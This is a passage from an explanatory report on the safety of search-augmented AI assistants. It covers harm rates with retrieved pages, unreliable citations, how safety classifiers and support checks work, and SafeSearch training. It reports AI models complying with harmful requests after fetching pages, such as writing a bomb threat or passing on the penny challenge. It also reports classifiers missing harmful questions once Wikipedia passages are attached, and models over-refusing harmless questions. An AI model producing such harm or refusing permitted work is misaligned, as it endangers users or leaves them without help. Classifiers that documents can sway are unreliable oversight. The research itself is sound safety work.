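Automated judges scored nearly all the answers in these studies, and they often disagree. In An and colleagues' check, Llama Guard 2 agreed with another judge in 85% of cases. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, one judge flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and another flagged 16.2% of the same answers. The absolute rates are therefore not very reliable. Comparisons between answers with and without documents are more reliable, because a judge that is too strict should be too strict in both cases, and the three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* showed broadly the same trends.

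Some scores also include responses that aren't answers. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B responded to the fetched page with another command to a tool in 47% of cases, and the judge scored these commands like any other text.

Another possible weakness is that the prompts in all three studies included an instruction to base answers on the documents, which might itself push a model to comply. But the prompts with irrelevant pages contained the same instruction, and harm didn't rise with them, so the instruction can't be the whole cause.

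A fourth study, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), let five models decide for themselves whether to search. It compared each model without search to three versions that could search Wikipedia or the web, using two sets of harmful requests and two sets of requests involving bias. Refusals fell in all 60 comparisons, though some differences were small. GPT-4o-mini, for example, refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without search and 85% with Wikipedia.

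On the other hand, a model that can choose whether to search may refuse a harmful request before searching. Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models harmful requests and an optional web tool. Qwen2.5-3B used the tool for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7%, and OpenAI's o4-mini for 1.4%. Experiments that supply a web page with every request will overstate the risk for assistants that rarely search when they receive a harmful one.

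The biggest limitation is the age and size of the models. Most were small when the researchers tested them, and even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. When Nawal and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on six commercial models, opposing pages raised the score in all of them. The rise was only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Separating fetching from answering helped five of the six models but made DeepSeek-V3 worse.

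There is only indirect evidence on whether retrieving documents makes the leading models of late 2026 less safe. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to a high proportion of single harmful requests. These results are encouraging, but comparing a new model with an old one doesn't show how retrieval affects the new one. Good scores on standard tests don't show this either. In its safety report on ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web, OpenAI wrote that its recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of harmful requests, which therefore "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes.

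Comparing finished products doesn't show whether search caused their unsafe answers. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported on a 2026 investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, whose researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. According to ASIS International, Perplexity, which is built around web search, assisted in 100% of responses, and Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Search may not explain Perplexity's result, since Meta AI assisted in 97% and a product's model, instructions and filters all affect its score. Only a test of the same product with search switched off could isolate the cause.

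*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) offers one sign that current models still fall back on their own knowledge. It tested what happens when a search tool refuses to return results for a question that has no answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tended to answer from memory. This shows that withholding documents doesn't stop a model from answering, but the questions weren't harmful, so it doesn't show that the two models would give dangerous answers.

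Outside researchers may find it difficult to test commercial models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left these models out because sending them hundreds of dangerous questions would have broken the companies' terms of service and could have led to a ban. They invited researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

### Inherited harm and model-produced harm

The experiments show two kinds of harm, and the difference matters for responsibility. Harm is inherited when the assistant passes on dangerous or offensive content from the retrieved text. "Kill your foster parents" was inherited from Reddit, and the instructions for the penny challenge from a news site, although Alexa made them worse by leaving out the warning. Harm is model-produced when the content wasn't in any retrieved text, as with the bomb threat.

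An investigator can compare the answer with the retrieved text, statement by statement, to see what came from the documents and what came from the model. Some answers will contain both. In the car chase guide, the fact that GPS trackers exist came from Wikipedia, the idea of using them to escape came from the model, and most of the other tips had no source in the documents.

A web page can contribute to a model's harmful answer without being the source of the harm. Qwen2.5-14B refused to write the threat until it had fetched the evacuation guide, so the guide contributed to the answer. But the guide consisted of safety advice, and its author couldn't have prevented the answer by writing more carefully. Taking the page down would deprive people of that advice, and another page on the same topic might have the same effect.

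Authors, website owners and search providers can therefore help prevent inherited harm, for example by correcting a page or ranking it lower, but they can do very little about model-produced harm. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests whether or not the prompt contains documents. The operator can choose a model trained this way, decide whether to fetch documents before or after the model receives the request, and check the answer before the user gets it. The user who asked for a bomb threat also bears some of the blame, unlike someone who asks an innocent question.

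In the foster parents case, investigators could find the Reddit post. But if an operator keeps only the answer and a link, and the page has since changed, nobody can establish whether a dangerous sentence came from the page or from the model. To make that possible, the operator would have to store the retrieved text as well.

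## Citing the source: what it tells the reader and what it leaves undone

Stored copies of the retrieved text help an investigator after something has gone wrong. The user usually gets only a site's name, a link, or a small number at the end of a sentence. People call all of these attribution, but they serve different purposes.

Suppose an assistant uses a gardening forum to answer a question about dandelions. It could do any of the following:

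1. Name the source: "This comes from the Green Lawns forum."
2. Link to the page, so that the user can open it.
3. Cite the page in support of a statement, which works only if the page actually contains the claim.
4. Mark the statement as someone else's view: "One forum member thinks salt is best."

Assistants often credit a source without linking to it, or link to pages that are irrelevant to the answer. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) produced with the BBC, contains many examples. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Google's Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, the answer credited several points to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the name "Gulf of America", it got nine links to VRT pages, including a 2012 article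 about a mumps outbreak.

Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. It linked to a relevant source, an interview with a politician, but did not identify the claim as the politician's opinion.

A source can also support a statement and still be the wrong one to use. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. A page giving the normal liver test range for men might exist and support the claim but still mislead a woman.

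### Citation recall and precision

Researchers have two standard measures of support, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define as follows:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A statement counts as fully supported if a reader would accept it with "According to the cited pages" in front. If no single page supports the whole statement but several together do, each page that supports part of it counts towards precision.

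Here is an invented answer with four statements and four citations:

| Statement | Cited page | Content of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Dandelions have a long taproot. | A | Describes the taproot |
| A piece of root left in the soil can grow into a new plant. | B | Compares lawnmowers |
| You can dig dandelions out in spring or autumn. | C and D | C recommends spring, D recommends autumn |
| Vinegar kills dandelions and leaves the grass unharmed. | None | |

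The citations fully support the statements about the taproot and the seasons, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Pages A, C and D count as supporting citations and page B doesn't, so precision is 3/4, or 75%.

A system can't get a good score by citing everything. If it attached all four pages to every statement, it would make 16 citations, and only the same three would be useful. Recall would still be 50%, and precision would fall to 19%.

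Recall gives equal weight to the two unsupported statements, although they differ greatly for the user. A better search would find a page confirming the statement about the root, which is true. The statement about vinegar is false, because vinegar damages grass too, and it is the only one that could ruin a lawn.

The measures also don't show whether a cited page is correct. An answer that recommended petrol and a match, with a link to the forum joke, would score 100% on both. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore also evaluates the sources' credibility. It splits each answer into small units and checks whether credible or non-credible pages support them.

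### How often citations fail

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check four AI search engines' answers to 1,450 queries. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%, almost the same as in the dandelion answer. Those systems are now old, but later audits have found similar problems.

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study, tested whether the sources that language models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that the study found answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents.

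In the EBU study of news answers, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. These included claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no sources, and wrong or unverifiable claims about sources.

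The rate varied widely by product, at 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used phrases such as "according to" a broadcaster but linked to a different organisation or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The test may have encouraged these phrases, since the broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their material where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini complied only in its wording. Users who don't name a broadcaster might see fewer of these phrases, but the missing links would be just as unhelpful.

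Journalists from the Finnish broadcaster Yle called some references "ceremonial citations" because they gave an impression of thorough research but didn't support the claims. The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since they were judging how rivals for their audience used their work. But anyone can open a link and check whether the source contains the claim.

The most detailed test of AI Overviews comes from Oumi, a company whose platform helps customers build AI models. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the test, which Oumi ran at the request of The New York Times. A program searched Google with questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, and saved each AI Overview and the exact passages its links pointed to. One model then checked whether the Overview answered the question correctly,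 and another checked whether the passages supported each claim.

Google's Gemini 3 model wrote the 1,609 AI Overviews in the main analysis. Of these, 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the passages. Another 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. Of the 4,876 individual claims, 67% had support.

The figures of 39% and 67% are compatible because an answer fails if any of its claims fails. The Overviews contained about three claims each, and if each claim had an independent 67% chance of being supported, 30% of the answers (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67) would be fully supported. Longer answers will therefore tend to look worse when researchers count whole answers.

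An unsupported claim in this test isn't necessarily false. The judge received only the linked passages, so another paragraph on the page might confirm the claim. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may use text outside those passages. The checks on the judges were also small. One covered a sample of 25 accurate Overviews, in which the support judge made few mistakes.

According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google said the study had "serious holes", partly because people don't normally ask questions like those in SimpleQA. That is a fair point about the exact percentages, but it doesn't explain why so many of the correct answers had weak support.

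Webb also found that answers became more accurate but less well supported after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. This comparison covers only 158 questions, whereas The Decoder reports 4,326 searches for the whole study.

### More links, but not always more support

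"Deep research" products, which search repeatedly and write long reports, can do better. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025 and used a language model to compare every statement with every listed source, about 80,000 pairs. GPT-5's citation accuracy, a measure similar to precision, was 31.4% in ordinary search mode and 79.1% in deep research mode. The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported fell from 58.9% to 12.5%.

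The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, so small differences between systems mean little, but this one is large. Other deep research products did much worse. YouChat's deep research product listed an average of 57 sources and left about two thirds of them uncited in the text.

Results also vary with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one set of research tasks ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another set, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

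How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers about news and was accurate in 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources less often than any other model, in 84.7% of answers, but was accurate in 93.7%.

These products can struggle even to identify a source. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* describes a test in which researchers gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* that the AI tools were wrong more than 60% of the time.

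### The argument that citing shifts the risk

An operator might still argue that a citation makes someone else responsible for the risk. The argument goes like this:

1. The answer names its source.
2. The user can check that source.
3. A user who relies on the answer without checking accepts the risk, and the publisher of the source is responsible for what it published.
4. So if the answer causes harm, the user or the source bears the risk, and the operator doesn't.

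The argument is fairly convincing in some cases. Suppose a journalist asks an assistant for last year's unemployment rate. The assistant gives a figure with a link to the national statistics office. The journalist opens the page, finds the same figure and prints it. If the office later admits the figure was wrong, it would be strange to put most of the blame on the assistant.

Someone who hears the figure from a smart speaker while cooking has no link to open and would have to remember the source's name and find the page on another device. Naming the source still helps, because the listener learns whether the claim came from a statistics office or a forum. But in practice the listener can't check the answer before using it, so the second premise is weak for spoken answers.

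Alexa named a local news site when it repeated the penny challenge to a ten-year-old, and an adult with a phone could have found the article. But a child that age may not know that a source needs checking. Even if the child could check it, adults don't normally let children accept the risk of an electric shock.

An answer may cite a page that doesn't contain the claim. If Gemini links to a CBC article for something CBC never published, CBC can't be responsible for it. Users can discover the error by opening the page, but those who trust the link are misinformed about the evidence as well as the subject.

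An error in an AI summary may still harm the publisher. The EBU cites BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. People held both AI companies and news brands responsible. In these cases the citation shifts part of the blame to the source, which is a reason to object to a bad citation, not to defend it.

Checking can also be impossible or take too long. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tried to collect the text of the pages that AI systems had listed, about 15% of the addresses returned an error because the page was paywalled or unavailable. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health answers, found an average of 16.6 citations per English answer, and 27.3 for ChatGPT. At two minutes a page, checking a ChatGPT answer would take almost an hour.

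Citations can also make people less inclined to check. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults AI search answers, some with reference links and some without. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid or invalid.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants ask their own questions and rate ChatGPT's replies, which came with no links, one or five. Some participants received relevant links, while others received random ones taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with no links. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one.

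If a link makes an answer more believable even when it leads to an irrelevant page, the operator gains trust from the citation while telling the user not to rely on the answer. This is a problem for the operator's argument that a link invites the user to check.

### How rarely people open the links

The best-known figures on real searches come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. In March 2025, Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked a link in it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

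Google said Pew's study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The method does have weaknesses. Pew repeated the searches in April to see what the results pages contained, so some people may have seen a different summary, or none. It also recorded only the first three links in each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the summary, which raises the 1% click rate. Even if the true rate were three times as high, people would click none of the summary's links in 97% of visits.

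*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same percentages and adds a statistical analysis that accounts for key features of the query. In that analysis, people who saw a summary were still less likely to click.

In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, about 22% and 12% of the time respectively. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers and often agreed with them without looking at any reference, even when a system's references were less accurate.

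In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address, so fewer people may have read a page. Those who checked trusted the answer less. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or seeing the address may have made them suspicious.

Rarely opening the links isn't always careless, since someone who wants to know the height of a mountain loses very little if the answer is wrong. None of these studies measures how often people open the links before they take a medicine or mix two cleaning products, which is the figure that matters most for safety. But an operator that expects users to catch dangerous errors by reading the sources is relying on something most users don't do.

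### What citations are still good for

Citations can help even if most people ignore them. Suppose 100,000 people receive the same wrong answer and 1% open a link. Those 1,000 people could notice the mistake, and if one in 100 of them reports it, the operator gets ten reports. If the operator then corrects the answer, later users benefit without having checked anything.

The charity Full Fact began testing Alexa after a reader's report, and it would have had little reason to investigate if Alexa had given no source. The EBU and Oumi also needed links to compare the answers with the cited pages.

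Correcting an answer after users report it helps later users, but the people who received it before the correction still bear the harm. The benefit also depends on the operator reading the reports and on many people receiving the same answer, because nobody else can catch a new mistake that a chatbot writes for one person.

Citing sources directly helps careful readers. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study based on interviews with American and Dutch doctors, one doctor chose Perplexity because it shows its sources. Doctors have the training to judge whether a medical source is reliable, but a patient given the same links may not know which journal to trust.

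Better-designed citations could help more people. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let users hover over a single claim about data and see the analysis steps behind it. In two online experiments, these citations could help people adjust their trust in a claim according to whether the evidence supported or contradicted it. The experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not whether they made better decisions.

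Trust alone is a less useful measure. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a randomised study in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations much more when they were split into separate claims with links to medical guidelines. That is an improvement only if the claims deserve the trust, and the experiments with invalid and random links show that trust can rise even when the claims don't deserve it.

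People hover more than they click, so an assistant could also show the evidence without making them leave the answer. One design in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to show whether a chatbot's answer is reliable, opens a panel with excerpts from the cited page. This saves time, but an excerpt can lose its context, as the first sentence of the penny article did.

Citations also give authors credit, which they deserve whether or not anyone clicks. A newspaper that spent three months on an investigation should have its name next to the findings. But credit doesn't fund the next investigation if readers never visit the newspaper's site, and Pew's figures suggest many won't.

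### Asserting, reporting and warning

The wording around a citation also affects what the user learns from it. An assistant that found the vinegar tip on a forum could write any of these sentences:

- **Assert:** "Vinegar kills dandelions and leaves the grass unharmed."
- **Report:** "A member of a gardening forum says that vinegar kills dandelions and leaves the grass unharmed."
- **Warn:** "A member of a gardening forum recommends vinegar for dandelions, but it also damages grass."

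The assertion is false. The report is true if someone on the forum wrote it, but a user who follows the advice could still ruin the lawn. The warning gives the user a reason not to follow it.

The usual test of citation support checks whether a statement matches its source. Liu and colleagues ask whether a reader would accept "According to the cited pages, ..." followed by the statement, so a false statement can pass if the cited page makes the same mistake. An assistant that drops the "according to" and states the claim in its own voice needs evidence that the claim is true, which a perfect citation score doesn't provide.

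A conversational system can attribute a claim to the wrong source. In the EBU study, Copilot credited a claim about climate change and forest fires to an analysis by the German broadcaster ZDF, when it came from a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, but SVT objected that it had not criticised him. The journalists in the study found that 6% of all answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact.

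Citing a source also does little to soften an instruction. A listener who hears "According to a forum, vinegar is harmless to grass" can doubt the claim. But if the system says "Here's something I found on the web" and then reads out a command to touch a penny to live prongs, the listener is still being told to do it. A safer version would describe the stunt instead: "A news site describes a dangerous stunt with a penny and a plug, and warns people not to try it."

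Warnings affect readers, though not always in the right way. In another part of their experiment, Li and Aral coloured parts of the AI answers to show the system's confidence, with orange for low and green for high. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the answers, whether the confidence was high or low. They tested colours rather than sentences, so the result is only indirect evidence about written warnings, but it suggests that a reminder of uncertainty can reduce trust in good information as well as bad. Less trust would be useful for the vinegar tip, but harmful for correct first aid advice that someone needs to follow quickly.

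Google's general disclaimer about mistakes, which The Decoder quotes, is the same under every AI answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. A specific warning would help more but take more work. To warn the user about vinegar, the assistant would have to find a second page that mentions the damage to grass and compare it with the forum post before answering.

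## Checking the answer before it is given

An operator that wants to add such a warning needs a generation-time check, like the socialbot teams' filters for offensive words. An operator can check the question, the search query, the retrieved text, the draft answer, or how well the draft matches its sources. Each check can catch only some of the four harms:

| What the check tests | Dangerous advice | Insult | False accusation | Harmful request |
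|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | No | No | No | If the wording shows the intent |
| Search query | No | No | No | If the wording shows the intent |
| Retrieved text | If the danger is obvious | If openly rude | Rarely | If the text contains the harmful material |
| Draft answer | If the danger is obvious | If openly rude | Rarely | Usually |
| Answer against sources | Only if the sources don't say it | Only if the sources don't say it | Only if the sources don't say it | Only if the sources don't say it |

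A harmless question, such as "How do I get moss off my patio?", can get a bad answer, which a check on the question alone would miss. That check can still identify a risky topic, such as medicine or a named person, and trigger stricter checks later.

A search query can look more innocent than the request behind it. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model asked how to kidnap someone in New York. The model might search for recent kidnapping cases to explain the legal consequences, then find details of the kidnappers' methods and pass them on.

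Checking the retrieved text can keep the petrol joke out of the prompt, but it misses anything harmful the model adds later. Checking the draft answer covers both harmful content copied from the web and harmful content the model produces itself. Accusations are still hard to check this way, because the wording of "He stole from three customers" doesn't show whether it is true.

### How a safety classifier works

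Many operators use a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, distinguish between input classifiers, which receive the question q, and output classifiers, which receive both q and the response r. A typical classifier works like this:

1. Its developer lists the forbidden categories, such as violent crime, hate speech and self-harm.
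2. People or other models label many examples as safe or unsafe under these categories.
3. The developer trains a language model to reproduce the labels. Meta made its Llama Guard classifiers from its Llama models in this way.
4. When a user asks something, the operator's software puts the question, and the draft answer if there is one, into a template with the list of categories.
5. The classifier returns a label or a probability. If the result is "unsafe", or the probability is above a chosen threshold, the software withholds the answer.

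Google's ShieldGemma, one of the three judges that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used, gives separate probabilities for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. With this judge, they counted an answer as unsafe if any of the four probabilities was above 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 would catch more harmful answers but block more harmless ones.

### How a support check works

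A support check tests whether the retrieved text entails each statement in the answer. A passage entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is true. "The shed is red and has two windows" entails "The shed is red", but not "The shed is old".

1. The software splits the draft into separate claims.
2. It pairs each claim with the passages that might support it.
3. A model estimates whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.
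4. Claims with a high enough entailment score pass.
5. The software deletes the other claims, asks the model to rewrite them, or withholds the answer.

Checking whether the retrieved pages support an answer before the user receives it is similar to measuring citation recall. The check can catch a weedkiller recipe combined from two pages, since neither page entails the combination. But like citation recall, it can't detect an error in the source.

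### A polite instruction that passes both checks

Suppose the assistant retrieves this forum post to answer the patio question: "Spray the moss with bleach, then add a little white vinegar to help it work faster." It drafts a friendly reply: "You could spray the moss with bleach, then add a little white vinegar to help it work faster. Enjoy your clean patio!" Bleach and vinegar react to produce chlorine gas, which can injure the lungs.

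The safety classifier receives an ordinary household question and a polite answer with no violence, hatred or sex in it. It might estimate the probability that the answer is dangerous at 0.08 (an invented figure), well below the threshold. A classifier that had learned enough chemistry could do better, but the usual tests provide little evidence about this. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, for example, left specialised advice, such as medical and legal questions, out of their benchmark because the category is often poorly defined and depends heavily on context.

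The support check is also difficult to apply to instructions, because they are neither true nor false. The software first has to turn an instruction into a claim, such as "Adding white vinegar helps bleach remove moss faster." The forum post contains that exact claim, so the claim passes with a very high score. A page about lawnmowers would have been a much safer source, but it would have failed the check.

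A longer quotation might not help either. If the post continued, "I ended up in hospital", its first sentence would still entail the claim, because in logic, adding a sentence to a passage never removes anything the passage entails. Real entailment models don't follow logic strictly, so the extra sentence might lower the score, but the definition of entailment doesn't require it to. A heading such as "Never do any of these" is different because it changes the meaning of the items below it.

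To catch the vinegar advice, the operator could check whether any retrieved page warns against it. That would work if the search had also found a page about the gas.

### One harmful answer in 1,000

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 90% of the harmful answers but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. For a million answers, the results would be:

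| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The check blocks 10,890 answers, and the share of these that are harmful is:

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8.3%

About eleven of every twelve blocked answers were harmless, but the check is still useful because it reduces the number of harmful answers that reach users from 1,000 to 100.

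A service that gives 100 million answers a day would block 999,000 harmless answers daily and still deliver 10,000 harmful ones. Human reviewers couldn't solve this, because at one minute per blocked answer the service would need almost 2,300 people working eight-hour shifts, and users would have to wait for their decisions.

If the check caught 99% of harmful answers instead of 90%, the number reaching users would fall to 1,000 a day, but the check would block just as many harmless answers. Lowering its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the number of harmless answers blocked to 99,900, and nearly half of all blocked answers would then be harmful.

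The operator could also send blocked answers to a slower second check. If that check kept 90% of the harmful answers blocked and released 90% of the harmless ones, the service would again block 99,900 harmless answers. But it would also release 9,000 harmful answers that the original check had caught, so 19,000 would reach users. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the answers could do. It probably is for film trivia, but probably not for doses of children's medicine.

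### Defences tested on real web pages

Nawal and colleagues tested several defences with the harmful requests and web pages from their 2026 study. When they ran Llama Guard 3 on the pages alone, it flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful act and 18.8% of those that opposed it. The low rates are only partly a failure of the classifier, because a check on the page has no good reason to block something like the fire-safety guide that led a model to write a bomb threat.

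With summaries of the pages, the average harm score was 0.58 points higher on the five-point scale than with no page. With only the best-matching chunks, it was 0.88 points higher, about the same as the 0.86-point increase with full pages in the main experiment. The best-matching chunks are also the most relevant, and relevance had weakened the models' refusals.

Checking the finished answer worked much better. In the main experiment, 28.7% of answers scored 3 or more for harmfulness without a retrieved page, and 47.1% did with one. With Llama Guard 3 as an output filter, these shares were 3.6% and 5.1%. Retrieval still made harmful answers more common, but the filter stopped most of them. Combining the filter with fetching the page before the harmful request arrived reduced the gap between the two shares from 1.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

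The filter's false-positive rate was 21% to 25%, far above the 1% in the example. A service with that rate would block more than 20 million harmless answers a day. Ordinary conversations would probably produce far fewer false positives, because the classifier in this test received a harmful request alongside every answer.

Nawal and colleagues also gave the classifier the request and the page together. It flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. This is their most encouraging result, but 488 is a small sample for a service with millions of users. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless pairs would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample that size, and it would block roughly 6,000 of every million harmless answers.

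The check also flagged far fewer pairs when the request showed no harmful intent, even though the pages were the same. Nawal and colleagues concluded that the check responded more to the request than to the page. It would therefore protect people poorly when they ask honest questions and get dangerous advice.

### Classifiers that change their verdict

Documents can affect classifiers as well as the models those classifiers monitor. She et al. had five classifiers judge each of 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages attached. The question was equally harmful both times, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

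On average, the input classifiers changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of questions. About 90% of those changes were for the worse, so it missed roughly 22 in every 100 harmful questions only because of the added passages.

Output classifiers changed their verdict on 8.4% of the model answers they judged. She et al. read 150 of these cases and found that 64% were changes for the worse. GPT-oss-20B ranked second for stability when judging questions but last when judging answers, so an operator can't choose a classifier for one task based on its results on the other.

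The length of the text doesn't seem to be the main reason verdicts changed, since a single passage changed many of them and further passages changed few more. For harmless questions that sound dangerous, the input classifiers changed their verdict in about 14% of cases, but two thirds of those changes were corrections. The researchers suggest that classifiers may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, which would explain why the passages made verdicts more accurate for harmless questions and less accurate for harmful ones.

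Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced the changes by only about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five input classifiers, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by giving the safety classifier only the question and the answer, and using the documents only for the support check. The classifier then can't check whether a strange sentence came from a source, but it can assess whether the sentence is dangerous without that information.

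### Training a model to search safely

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan and colleagues changed the model instead of adding a filter. They used reinforcement learning to train search agents, which are models that write their own queries and can search several times before answering. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

For ordinary quiz questions, the model earned a point for a correct answer. For harmful requests, an unsafe answer scored −1.5, and a safe one scored between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it was. A safe answer could, for example, explain the law or suggest a legal alternative. Each query also earned a small score, so the reward was roughly:

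reward = answer score + 0.01 × total query score

A safe query scored 1 and an unsafe one −3.5. The query score had a weight of only 0.01, but training applied it when the model finished writing the query, so it directly encouraged safe searches.

Zhan and colleagues tested models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows the share of their answers that were harmful, for three sets of harmful requests. "Before" refers to agents trained only to answer quiz questions correctly.

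| Test set | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark | 51.4% | 14.3% | 32.4% | 2.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 63.5% | 15.0% | 36.3% | 0.2% |
| WildTeaming | 88.6% | 48.9% | 87.3% | 1.9% |

The larger model's harmful answers fell by more than 90% on every set, and it did about as well on the quiz questions as before. The smaller model's harmful answers fell by 72%, 76% and 45%, and it still answered nearly half of the WildTeaming requests harmfully.

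Filters alone did little on the Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark. Blocking unsafe queries reduced the 7B agent's rate from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents reduced it to 31.7%. When Zhan and colleagues trained the model without the query score, a small bonus for safe searches, its rate was 8.9% instead of 2.2%.

Part of the improvement came from searching less. On the same benchmark, the 7B agent ran searches in response to 72.8% of harmful requests before the safety training and 21.8% afterwards. Searching less is sensible when a request is harmful, but it means the result isn't evidence that the model became equally good at handling risky documents.

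GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored the answers both during training and in the final test, so the agents may have learned to produce answers that this particular model scores well. The safety training also used requests from the WildTeaming collection, so the other two sets are better evidence of how the method works on unfamiliar requests. All the searches ran on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the open web contains much worse material.

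### Refusing harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make a model too cautious. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term over-refusal for rejecting requests that look unsafe but are harmless.

In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave models harmless questions with mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. In one example, a question about how to assess chest pain comes with ordinary medical advice and a passage about a fake medical certificate. The user has done nothing wrong, and the model could answer from the medical advice.

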